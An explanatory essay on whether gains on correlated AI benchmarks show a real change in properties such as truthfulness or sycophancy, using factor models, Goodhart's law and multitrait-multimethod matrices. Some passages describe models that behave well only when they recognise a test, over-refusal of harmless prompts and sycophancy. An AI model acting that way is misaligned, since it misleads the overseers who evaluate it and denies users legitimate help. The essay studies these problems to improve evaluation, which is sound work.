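# Whether gains on correlated benchmarks show that a trained property really changed

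## What a claim of improvement says and how it can be wrong

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, track progress with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers, such as 500 exam questions scored by the percentage a model gets right. Some benchmarks test knowledge or reasoning. Others are meant to measure traits such as truthfulness, honesty or resistance to misuse, and developers cite them as evidence that a round of training made a model better behaved. Psychologists have long had to infer traits from scores on intelligence and personality tests, but in AI this inference is not yet well supported. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a difficulty common to tests of ability and tests of safety, which is that scores can improve while the property behind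 them remains uncertain.

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a more truthful model and trains it on benchmark A, whose multiple-choice questions put a true statement next to popular misconceptions. The score on A rises from 50 to 70 percent. The developer then runs two similar benchmarks. Benchmark B has 200 multiple-choice questions about health rumors, and its score rises from 60 to 66 percent. Benchmark C asks for short written answers to factual questions, and its score stays at 55 percent. Existing models that do well on A also tend to do well on B and C. The developer announces that the model has become more truthful and cites the gain on B as confirmation.

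### The basic terms

The target property is the trait the developer wants to change, in this case truthfulness. Nobody can observe it directly, only the model's answers. Psychologists call such a trait a construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a construct with a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook.

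Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to bring its outputs closer to the examples it receives or to outputs that earn a reward. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller, more specific body of material. Benchmark A is an optimized benchmark because its score guided the training. It would also count as optimized if a close imitation of its score had guided the training. B and C are held-out benchmarks, which test the same property but played no part in the training or the choice of method. The 6-point gain on B is transfer, meaning improvement on a test that the training did not aim at. Because the three benchmarks start from different levels, gains are easier to compare as headroom closed, which is the gain divided by the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score. The headroom closed is 20 of 50 points on A (40 percent), 6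 of 40 on B (15 percent), and zero on C.

To find the correlation between two benchmarks across models, a tester runs many models on both and checks whether those that score high on one also score high on the other. A correlation near 1 means that the two scores rise and fall together from model to model, and one near 0 means that they are unrelated. Agreement between different tests of the same property is convergent evidence, and weaker agreement between tests of different properties is discriminant evidence. A tester needs both, because if A agrees with a chemistry exam as closely as with B, the agreement between A and B has little to do with truthfulness in particular. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these two criteria, which the psychologists Campbell and Fiske set out in 1959, to model rankings on AI benchmarks. However, such rankings compare many models with one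 another, while the developer's announcement compares one model with an earlier version of itself.

### Three claims of increasing strength

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, reduces the matter to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. "The model has become more truthful" can express at least three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

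The weakest claim is the score claim, that the score on a benchmark rose. Readers usually take even this to cover new questions of the same kind. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together justify that inference. The test items must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; they must be independent draws from a single population of items; and there must be enough of them. If the developer trained on A's own questions, the first condition fails, and the 70 percent applies only to those questions. Testing the model on new questions written by the same method would fix this.

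The property claim is the stronger claim that behavior changed across tests of the property. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide this step into two questions. The first, which is mostly empirical, is whether the results hold on other benchmarks, with other material and other scoring rules. The second, which requires an argument about meaning, is whether these benchmarks together cover what people mean by the property. In the invented case, supporting the property claim requires gains on held-out benchmarks that differ from A in subject and format, with no comparable gain on tests of unrelated things.

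A correlation across models cannot substitute for those gains, because two tests can rank models in the same order even when the models perform much worse on one of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how this happened with ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, well-known models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same.

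The strongest claim is the use claim, that the model's behavior changed when people actually use it. Direct evidence would be a sample of real conversations from before and after the training, with someone checking the model's statements. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why benchmark results alone seldom support this claim. A study of exam questions and a study of reviewed legal memos may both be sound, and both be labeled "legal reasoning", without the first providing any premise for the second. The product may add a search tool, users may ask different things, and a lawyer may or may not catch the errors. His real example is a set of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented content). The vendors inferred this from how they had built the tools, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent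 of queries.

Salaudeen and colleagues give the general rule that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. In the invented case, the developer has decent evidence for a score claim on B, some for a property claim, and none for a use claim.

### Rival explanations

Several truthfulness scores can rise together for at least five reasons other than greater truthfulness.

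The model may have learned the test items or their format. Suppose the true option in A is often the longest. A model that learns to pick long options will gain a lot on A, a little on B if the true option there also tends to be the longest, and nothing on C, which has no options, and this matches the pattern of 20, 6 and 0. A method effect is the part of a score that comes from how a test is built or scored rather than from the property.

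Method effects can be large. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied models that developers had trained on mathematics and then tested on other subjects. On one question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put its B in a box, using mathematical typesetting. Both were right, but a scoring program that reads only boxes marks the original model's answer wrong. On 500 science questions, the trained model scored 30.6 points higher than the original under that program, but 9.8 points higher when the same outputs were scored by a program that reads stated answers with or without a box. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, Lyu attributes 82 percent of the reported multiple-choice gain outside mathematics to format. That figure depends on the choice of prompts and scoring programs. In a larger pair of models, trained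 by another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

Familiarity with a type of task works in a similar way. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied fine-tuned mathematics models that led the original model by 27 points on average. When every model, including the original, was given a short round of practice on the test task, the lead almost vanished, though versions trained on a stronger model's outputs kept an advantage. The practice was itself training on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the original model some skill as well as familiarity. Not every gain is of this kind. *WildSci* (2026) tracks a model through training on multiple-choice science questions. Within 20 training steps, about 95 percent of its responses contained an answer that the scoring program could read, and accuracy kept rising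 well after that.

A second possibility is that the training raised general capability. If the developer's material contains a lot of reliable factual text, the model will know more and get more truthfulness questions right, just as it will get more geography questions right. Its answers will be better, but its disposition to tell the truth when it knows the truth may not have changed. To check for this, researchers use a general capability score, one number that summarizes a model's results on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is a serious worry because so much of the variation between models is in general capability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed a public leaderboard and found that the usual statistical methods for extracting separate abilities from scores tend to measure model size instead.

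A model can also improve its score by becoming more cautious. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, and one that refuses every request gives no harmful answers. Declining to answer or admitting ignorance is called abstention, and it is often the right response. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. A benchmark that counts only false statements, or only harmful answers, will reward both. In one experiment in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models resisted over 90 percent of harmful prompts after safety training, but they also refused over 20 percent of prompts that merely looked harmful. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat people who defend computer systems, argues that current safety benchmarks measure only how often models resist harmful prompts, not how often they refuse harmless ones.

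A score can rise by chance even if training didn't improve the model, and choosing the best of several versions tends to make the chance gain larger. For example, ten trained versions might be no better than the original, each with a 60 percent chance of answering any of B's 200 questions correctly. If the answers are independent, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around 60, and the best of the ten will be about 5 points too high on average. Real versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so their scores would vary less. Still, a developer who picks the version with the best score on B could get most of the 6-point gain this way, and B would no longer be a held-out benchmark.

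Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured the effect of chance by testing a model twice with no training in between. On 200 mathematics problems, with one answer to each, the model seemed to have lost the ability to solve 9 problems and gained the ability to solve 6 others. A refusal test that was too small also showed a false 10-point drop in safety. Few benchmark papers account for chance. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences, and only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

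Finally, a model may behave well only when tested. This can happen through evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in an obviously artificial exam but comply with the same request from a customer. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, offers a hint of this. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the other hazardous episodes. The episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways too, and *SayDo* suggests that awareness did not systematically change the outcomes. Conversely, *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because nothing there has consequences.

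A developer can at least look for warning signs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares evaluations with ordinary use by how often the model remarks that it is being tested. The rates were similar except on one evaluation, which used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The report acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without saying so.

### When the property is several behaviors

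Truthfulness often has several parts that can change separately. The same is true of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) cites work in which agreeing with a user's statements and adopting a user's perspective respond differently to long conversations. A model can also be factually accurate without being honest. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, models with higher factuality scores had somewhat higher honesty scores overall. Yet GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, and the lowest honesty score, 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the older GPT-4o. Someone who trained for factuality and claimed an improvement in honesty would have been badly wrong in that case.

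Benchmark papers often don't settle what they measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78 percent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but about half of the definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. The reviewers single out alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and give "harmlessness" as an example. In 61 percent of the papers, the property measured was a composite of several parts. Only 35 percent compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar properties, a comparison needed for convergent evidence. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment, and when two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also omits benchmarks that companies publish outside the conferences.

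A gain can therefore be real and narrow. The model in the invented case may have learned to reject popular misconceptions. That would explain score changes of 20, 6 and 0, because A is full of misconceptions, B contains a few, and C asks about ordinary facts. A preference for long options would also explain these changes. Reynolds argues more generally that many descriptions of a success can fit the scored items equally well, and that more items made by the same rule may not help distinguish between them. A fourth multiple-choice benchmark on misconceptions, with the same quirk in its options, would help little here. Asking for written answers about the misconceptions in A would be much more informative, because a model that had learned only to pick long options would show no gain.

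## Why benchmarks that agree across models can part after training

In the invented case, existing models that do well on A also tend to do well on B and C, yet training changed the three scores by very different amounts. A simple account of where scores come from explains how this can happen and suggests a test the developer could run.

### Where a score comes from

Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is a weighted sum of three parts: the model's general capability, its truthfulness, and a part unique to the benchmark, such as skill with its question format. The unit is the standard deviation across existing models, so a capability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model. For both A and B, let the formula be

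score = 0.9 × capability + 0.3 × truthfulness + unique part

and let the unique part have a variance of 0.10. If the three parts vary independently from model to model, capability contributes 0.81 (the square of 0.9) to the variance of the scores, truthfulness 0.09 and the unique part 0.10, for a total of 1. A and B share capability and truthfulness but not the unique parts, so their correlation across models is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

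Nearly all of this agreement comes from capability. If neither benchmark measured truthfulness and nothing else changed, the correlation would still be 0.81 / 0.91 = 0.89. A correlation of 0.90 between two truthfulness benchmarks is therefore almost no evidence that either one measures truthfulness.

The table adds a chemistry exam with a weight of 0.9 on capability and none on truthfulness. It shows how each score changes when training raises one part by one standard deviation of that part.

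| What training raises | Change in A | Change in B | Change in the chemistry exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.90 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Truthfulness | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| The part unique to A | +0.32 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.32 is the square root of 0.10. If models' scores on A have a standard deviation of 15 points, training that moves only the unique part by 0.32 of that adds about 5 points to A and leaves B unchanged. Someone who saw only the scores on A could not tell this from a real gain in truthfulness, which would add 4.5 points.

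A developer who trains on A directly can also raise the unique part by much more than one standard deviation. If few existing models were trained on A, the unique part varies little among them, so it hardly lowers the correlation. Raising it by four standard deviations would add about 19 points to A, close to the gain in the invented case, and B would still not change.

The correlation does support using A to choose among models that were not trained on it. If one of these models scores 2 standard deviations above average on A, we can expect it to score about 1.8 standard deviations above average on B, because a model that stands out on A usually does so because it is more capable.

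### The proportional-gains test

If training changed only truthfulness, each benchmark should rise by its weight on truthfulness times the size of the change. That size is unknown but the same for every benchmark, so it cancels when the developer divides one gain by another, and the ratio of the gains must equal the ratio of the weights. Two benchmarks with equal weights must gain equally, and one with half the weight of A must gain half as much as A.

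In the invented case, the gains were 20 points on A, 6 on B and 0 on C. Ignoring sampling error, a change in truthfulness alone could explain these gains only if B's weight on truthfulness were three tenths of A's and C's weight were zero, which would mean that C does not measure truthfulness. The developer could accept that and discard C, but this would be awkward because the developer had just offered C as a test of truthfulness.

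VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, worked out this reasoning for psychological questionnaires. Psychologists often use factor analysis to look for a few unobserved quantities, called latent factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. When a single factor accounts for them well, researchers tend to assume that anything that changes the answers does so by changing the factor. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call the model "structural" with this assumption and "basic" without it. The basic model fits equally well whether a treatment works through the factor or acts directly on individual questions.

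Researchers can test the structural model by dividing a treatment's effect on each question by that question's weight on the factor. If the model is true, the results must all be equal. If a randomized treatment changes the answers to one question but not another, the model is false, however well a single factor fits the correlations.

They built two formal tests on this. The first estimates the weights from the correlations, then checks whether the effects are proportional to them. It needs at least three questions and can give the wrong result if the questions' unique parts are related to one another. The second doesn't use the weights. It checks whether the differences between groups follow the same pattern on every question, so it needs at least three groups. A developer could use the original model and two trained versions as the groups. If one version gains 10 points on A and 5 on B,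 and the other gains 20 on A, the pattern holds only if the second version gains 10 on B.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt use the example of the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a set of five statements for which a single factor accounts well for the correlations. Under the structural model, the proportionality required for a treatment must also hold for an outcome such as death. In a survey of about 13,000 people, those who agreed more strongly with any of four of the statements were 15 to 28 percent less likely to die in the next four years. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the difference was 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero. Both tests rejected the structural model, with p-values below one in a billion. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt stress that the rejection doesn't make the scale a bad one or show which structure is right. Passing the test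 once would also prove little, but passing it with many treatments and outcomes would be real evidence for the model.

Schooling is a closer parallel to training. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, used data on 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and took ten cognitive tests at about 70. Scores on all ten tests correlated positively, and a single general factor fitted them well. If schooling worked by raising general ability, it should raise each test score in proportion to that test's weight on the factor. In the best-fitting model, however, schooling acted directly on seven of the tests and not on the general factor. The result is suggestive, because schooling was not randomly assigned and the rival models also fitted well in absolute terms. It does show that scores on ten tests can correlate across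 people without years of education raising them all together.

Drug trials have the same problem. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) examines a 17-item depression scale and notes that the side effects of antidepressants correlate with ratings on the items that cover the same symptoms. Those ratings can then change without a corresponding change in the depression the scale is meant to measure.

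Benchmarks complicate the test because they share at least two factors, capability and truthfulness. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt extend their result to several factors, but in general it can be checked only if there are more scores than factors. Suppose that after training the chemistry exam score rises by 0.18 and A by 0.48. The exam gain implies that capability rose by 0.2, which explains 0.18 of the gain on A. The remaining 0.30 would require truthfulness to rise by a full standard deviation. Two unknowns can be fitted to any two numbers, so the developer needs B to check this explanation. B has the same weights as A, so it must also rise by 0.48 if the explanation is right. If B rises by only 0.18, the extra gain on A came from the part unique to A.

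### What breaks the test in practice

The formula assumes that equal changes in the property produce equal changes in the score, which is often false. One reason is that scores can't exceed 100 percent. If A rises from 50 to 70 percent and another benchmark from 96 to 98, A gains ten times as many points. But the second benchmark had only 4 points left to gain and gained half of them, while A gained 40 percent of its remaining points. The gains are also similar in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), at 0.85 for A and 0.71 for the other benchmark. A developer who compared points would conclude that the gains weren't proportional, when they may have been.

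All-or-nothing scoring distorts gains in another way. Suppose a task has five steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the steps are independent, its score on the whole task rises from 33 to 59 percent. A benchmark that scored each step separately would show a gain of 10 points instead of 26 for the same improvement.

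Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, study experiments with several imperfect measures of one unobserved outcome. They advise researchers to collect measures that respond linearly, because it is harder to judge how well a statistical model fits right-or-wrong data. They also warn against using standard deviations as the unit, although doing so is convenient in the example of A and B. A standard deviation depends on the sample, so the same 5-point gain looks smaller on a leaderboard of very different models than on one of similar models. It is safer to express both gains and weights in raw points.

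The weights are the hardest part to find, and Fu and Green show two ways to do it. A researcher can compare the treatment's effects on the measures, so a measure that moves half as much as another gets half the weight. This works only if the treatment affects the measures solely through the outcome, which is in doubt when a developer has trained on one of the benchmarks. A researcher can instead use the correlations between measures, which requires their errors to be unrelated. If the two methods give very different weights, at least one assumption is wrong. In the invented case, the effects give B three tenths of A's weight. If correlations across models give the two similar weights, as they would in the worked example, something other than the shared factors moved A.

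Correlations across models are also a weak guide here because they mostly reflect capability. In the worked example, a single factor would be nearly identical to capability, so the developer would be testing whether training acted like an increase in capability rather than in truthfulness. Kearns found that factors from a public leaderboard tend to measure model size, which suggests that this is a real danger. To estimate the weights on truthfulness, a developer would need models that differ in truthfulness but hardly at all in capability.

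Even good weights across models may not describe change within one model. *Beyond Structure and Change* compares how abilities vary together across people with how they change together over time. In its first study, a general factor explained 58 and 52 percent of the variance in abilities at two testing dates, and people's scores on it correlated at 0.89. The strongest common pattern in how their abilities changed explained 22 percent. In another study, there was no evidence of common change over one yearly interval. Human development differs from fine-tuning, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model's abilities to change together more consistently.

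Finally, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's significance calculations assume many independent subjects, but a developer typically has one model before training and one after, and the models on a leaderboard often share ancestors and training data. The developer can still compare the gains with the predicted ratio, allow for sampling error in the questions, and repeat the training on several base models. This comparison will reveal gross mismatches, such as 20 points against 0, but will reveal little about smaller differences, such as 20 against 15.

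### Goodhart's law

The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. All four can affect benchmarks, but only one explains the flat line on B in the worked example.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from selection. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for noise. This happens with every imperfect measure, even when the noise is unbiased. A model that scores 2 standard deviations above average on A is expected to be only 0.6 standard deviations above average in truthfulness. Keeping the best-scoring of ten trained versions inflates the score for the same reason.

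*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the measure beyond the range in which anyone observed its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's tolerance, which changes the relation between its readings and wind damage. Among existing models, high scores for making few false statements may correlate with knowledge. A model trained far past all of them may reach its score by stating almost nothing, and no correlation among the earlier models would have indicated this.

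*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervention, and it occurs when training raises only the part unique to A. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher who changes students' grades without improving their learning. A related case is an intervention on something between the goal and the measure. If a model grades the answers, its internal evaluation of an answer lies between the answer's truthfulness and its score. Training another model to write in a tone that improves this evaluation will raise the score without making the answers truer.

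Causal Goodhart also covers intervention on a shared cause. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, students take two correlated tests, and a teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. The correlation between the tests will probably fall, because test-taking skill, which helped the same students do well on both, no longer separates them. In the worked example, if every developer brought its models to the same level of capability, only truthfulness and the parts unique to each benchmark would still vary, and the correlation between A and B would fall from 0.90 to 0.47 (0.09 divided by 0.19). Scores on both benchmarks could still be excellent.

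The correlation can also fall because training on A becomes common. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt note that a treatment that directly affects some questions will change the factor structure once enough people in the sample have received it. If many developers trained on A to different degrees, so that the variance of its unique part rose from 0.10 to 0.50, its correlation with B would fall to 0.76. A correlation measured on last year's models may therefore be out of date for this year's.

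*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent that knows the measure and has other goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A team whose funding depends on a leaderboard has a similar incentive. A model that recognized tests and behaved well only during them would also be an example if it did so to pursue its own goal, but a model can react to the look of a test without having such a goal.

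When a measure differs from the goal, optimizing the measure further can become useless or even harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these cases the weak and the strong Goodhart's law, and proves that which one holds depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If the distribution is long-tailed, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not extremely rare, pushing the measure higher can make results on the goal worse. In the weighted sum above, extra training on the unique part of A only wastes effort, but real training may also do harm.

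### Three sycophancy benchmarks followed through training

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) report a case in which benchmarks with the same label moved in opposite directions. To find out when models become sycophantic, they ran three published sycophancy benchmarks on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at four successive stages of training: the base model, which has learned only to continue text; the model after fine-tuning on instructions and responses; the model after preference training on pairs of better and worse responses; and the final release.

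On all three benchmarks, a higher score means more sycophancy. SycEval uses mathematical and medical questions. When a model answers correctly, a simulated user pushes back with a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented expert or paper. The score is the share of these challenges that make the model switch to a wrong answer. In the benchmark by Perez and colleagues, a user describes their background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often the model sides with the user, and 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT mainly uses requests for personal advice. Its score averages how often the model validates the user's feelings, how often it avoids direct guidance and how often it accepts a questionable premise.

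| Benchmark | SmolLM3, base to final | OLMo 3, base to final | Tülu 3, base to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9% to 42.6% | 78.4% to 67.9% | 59.0% to 45.7% |
| Perez | 71.4% to 91.7% | 71.6% to 93.5% | 72.1% to 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2% to 74.5% | 52.9% to 86.8% | 47.5% to 74.0% |

In all three models, one score fell and the other two rose. SmolLM3's measured sycophancy fell 23 points on SycEval but rose 33 points on ELEPHANT, so a developer who had run only SycEval could have announced a drop in sycophancy.

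This comparison is less secure than it looks because the base models have no chat format. Yang and colleagues gave them plain text to complete, and many of the answers were incoherent. Only about a third of the base models' ELEPHANT answers passed a coherence check, and the base scores in the table use only those. Counting all answers would lower SmolLM3's base score to about 30 percent, so the filter makes its increase smaller, but the answers that passed may not be typical. Other language models graded the answers, with a different grader for each benchmark. The sample is also narrow, with only three small models.

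The scores also diverge in the later stages, though less sharply and not in every model. These stages avoid the problem with prompts because every model used its chat format from instruction tuning onward. Between instruction tuning and the final release, SmolLM3's SycEval score fell by another 10.8 points, while its Perez score fell by 0.1 and its ELEPHANT score by 2.1. In Tülu 3, SycEval fell by 5.2 points while Perez rose by 8.7. In OLMo 3, all three scores rose.

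These stages also allow an informal version of the test that needs no weights. From the base model to instruction tuning, SmolLM3's scores changed by −12.5 on SycEval, +20.4 on Perez and +35.4 on ELEPHANT. If a single trait explained all three changes, later changes would have to keep the same proportions, even if SycEval scores fell as the trait increased. SycEval then fell another 10.8 points, which would require ELEPHANT to rise by about 31, more than the 23 points left before its maximum. A ceiling could have limited the rise, but ELEPHANT fell slightly, so no set of weights on one trait fits these scores if they are taken at face value.

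Improved mathematical ability may explain much of the fall on SycEval. SmolLM3's rate of giving in dropped from 65.6 to 25.2 percent on mathematics but rose from 66.1 to 80.2 percent on medicine. A model that is better at mathematics can presumably recheck its answer and keep it, with no change in how sycophantic it is. The combined score also exaggerates the fall, because it counts only questions that the model first answers correctly, so mathematics gets more weight as the model improves at it. With equal weight for the two subjects, the fall would be about 13 points instead of 23.

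A defender of the benchmarks could reply that they cover different behaviors, so they need not move together. Yang and colleagues make a similar point, noting that SycEval has objectively right answers, while the other two concern opinions and advice. The training also wasn't designed to lower any of the three scores, and three models are too few to show how closely the scores agree across models. The study is therefore evidence that benchmarks sharing a label can diverge during training, but it doesn't show that highly correlated benchmarks did.

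The reply is largely right, but it makes claims about "sycophancy" harder to support. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people in three studies rate chatbot conversations, and found three facets that they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In the study that established the scale, the correlations between facets ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic scored higher on all three, which fits the researchers' view that the facets share an underlying trait. However, excitement was associated with favorable views of the chatbot and obsequiousness with unfavorable ones. By VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's reasoning, facets that all increase with a single trait shouldn't relate to an outside variable in opposite directions.

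These ratings compare conversations, not models, and they leave out the factual questions that SycEval uses, but they are another reason to keep claims narrow. For SmolLM3, the SycEval result supports the claim that the final model gives up correct mathematical answers under pressure less often than the base model did.

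## Checking what the benchmarks measure

Scores on the three sycophancy benchmarks diverged during training partly because the benchmarks measure different behaviors under the same name. A developer can find many such mismatches before training by comparing how existing models score on several benchmarks. The standard procedure comes from psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a correlation between two tests of the same trait means little until researchers compare it with other correlations.

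The multitrait-multimethod matrix is based on the idea that every test combines a trait with a method. Scores on two honesty questionnaires can correlate because both measure honesty or because both are questionnaires. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs at least two traits and two methods, and must measure each trait by each method. The matrix is the table of correlations among all the resulting tests.

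One of the earliest matrices they found, from 1934, covers schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Peers' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. A likely reason is the halo effect, in which people who like a child rate that child highly on everything.

### A small matrix for two properties

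Suppose a tester runs 50 existing models on four benchmarks, two that measure truthfulness and two that measure refusal of harmful requests. For each property, one benchmark uses multiple choice and the other asks for free-form answers, which another model grades. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that should be independent of each other, and there is little reason to expect truthful models to refuse more harmful requests.

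| | Truthfulness, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Truthfulness, free answers | Refusal, free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.85) | | |
| Truthfulness, free answers | 0.50 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Refusal, free answers | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which measure how consistent each benchmark's scores are. The other numbers are correlations across the 50 models, and Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for interpreting them.

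Tests that measure the same property by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero. The two truthfulness benchmarks correlate at 0.50. If the 50 models are unrelated, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68, so these benchmarks meet that standard. The two refusal benchmarks correlate at 0.25, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.49, so they may not be correlated at all.

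This agreement should also exceed the correlations between tests that share neither property nor method, which here are 0.15 and 0.20. Truthfulness passes easily at 0.50, and refusal barely passes at 0.25. Published tests often failed this requirement, though Campbell and Fiske admit that it seems too obvious to state. In the best data they examined, clinical psychology students were rated on 22 traits by staff, teammates and themselves. Only 13 traits did clearly better than chance on this criterion for every pair of rater groups.

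A harder requirement is that tests of the same property should correlate more strongly than tests of different properties that share a method. Neither property meets it. The two multiple-choice benchmarks correlate at 0.55 and the two model-graded ones at 0.60, while the two truthfulness benchmarks correlate at only 0.50. A model's rank on multiple-choice truthfulness would therefore be a better predictor of its rank on multiple-choice refusal than of its rank on written truthfulness.

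The last criterion is that the properties should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method is used. The tester can't check this with only two properties, because they have just one correlation between them. Adding sycophancy as a third property would give three correlations, and the strongest in one format should also be the strongest in the other.

The matrix also gives a rough estimate of the method effect. Multiple-choice truthfulness correlates at 0.55 with multiple-choice refusal but at 0.15 with free-answer refusal. If the benchmarks are about equally reliable, the shared format accounts for the 0.40 difference.

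The correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 are harder to explain. More capable models may do better on everything, or both formats may reward close attention to instructions. Campbell and Fiske discuss the same difficulty in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, a general factor explained 61 percent of the systematic variance, the question format a little over 21 percent and the subject a little over 11 percent. The general factor could have reflected real competence in both subjects or skill at taking tests. Campbell and Fiske saw no way to tell which without more varied methods and more distinct traits.

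Two tests of a trait may disagree because neither measures it well, because only one does, or because the trait is not a single thing. The third explanation is plausible for refusal, since a model that picks "decline to help" in an exam may still help when someone asks.

They also point out that agreement is easier to show than difference. Agreement between two clearly distinct methods is enough as a minimum, but nobody can show that a test differs from tests of every other trait. In the example, the truthfulness benchmarks could still be measuring knowledge, because the tester did not include a knowledge exam.

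### Allowing for measurement noise

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as regions on one scale. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways. A tester can estimate reliability by splitting a benchmark's questions into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. The full benchmark is more reliable than either half because it has more questions. The usual estimate of its reliability is 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves, so a correlation of 0.67 gives a reliability of 0.80.

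Noise in either benchmark lowers the correlation between them. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(first reliability × second reliability)

For the two truthfulness benchmarks, this gives 0.50 / √(0.90 × 0.80), or 0.59. The correlation rises to 0.30 between the refusal benchmarks, 0.63 between the multiple-choice benchmarks, and 0.75 between the model-graded ones. Both properties still fail the third criterion, so noise was not the reason they failed.

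When one benchmark is much noisier than the others, the noise can explain why its correlations with them are lower. If the free-answer truthfulness benchmark had so few questions that its reliability was 0.40 instead of 0.80, its correlation with multiple-choice truthfulness would fall from 0.50 to 0.35, while the correlation between the two multiple-choice benchmarks would stay at 0.55. The format would then appear to matter more, although only the number of questions had changed. Correcting the first correlation for unreliability would give 0.59 in either case.

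The correction removes only random noise. If the grading model always gives long answers higher scores, this bias affects both halves of the benchmark, and the reliability will look excellent.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, build the correction for measurement error into the matrix by using several questions for most traits, then test statistically whether the criteria hold. Their example uses data on 18,047 students and five traits, including achievement and belief in one's own ability, in each of five school subjects. The school subject takes the place of the method. On average, the same trait in two subjects correlated at 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than the correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than between different traits in the same subject. Marsh and colleagues treat the influence of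 the subject as more than error, because a student's attitude to physics is interesting in itself. Their approach would be hard to apply to benchmarks because testers usually have only dozens of models.

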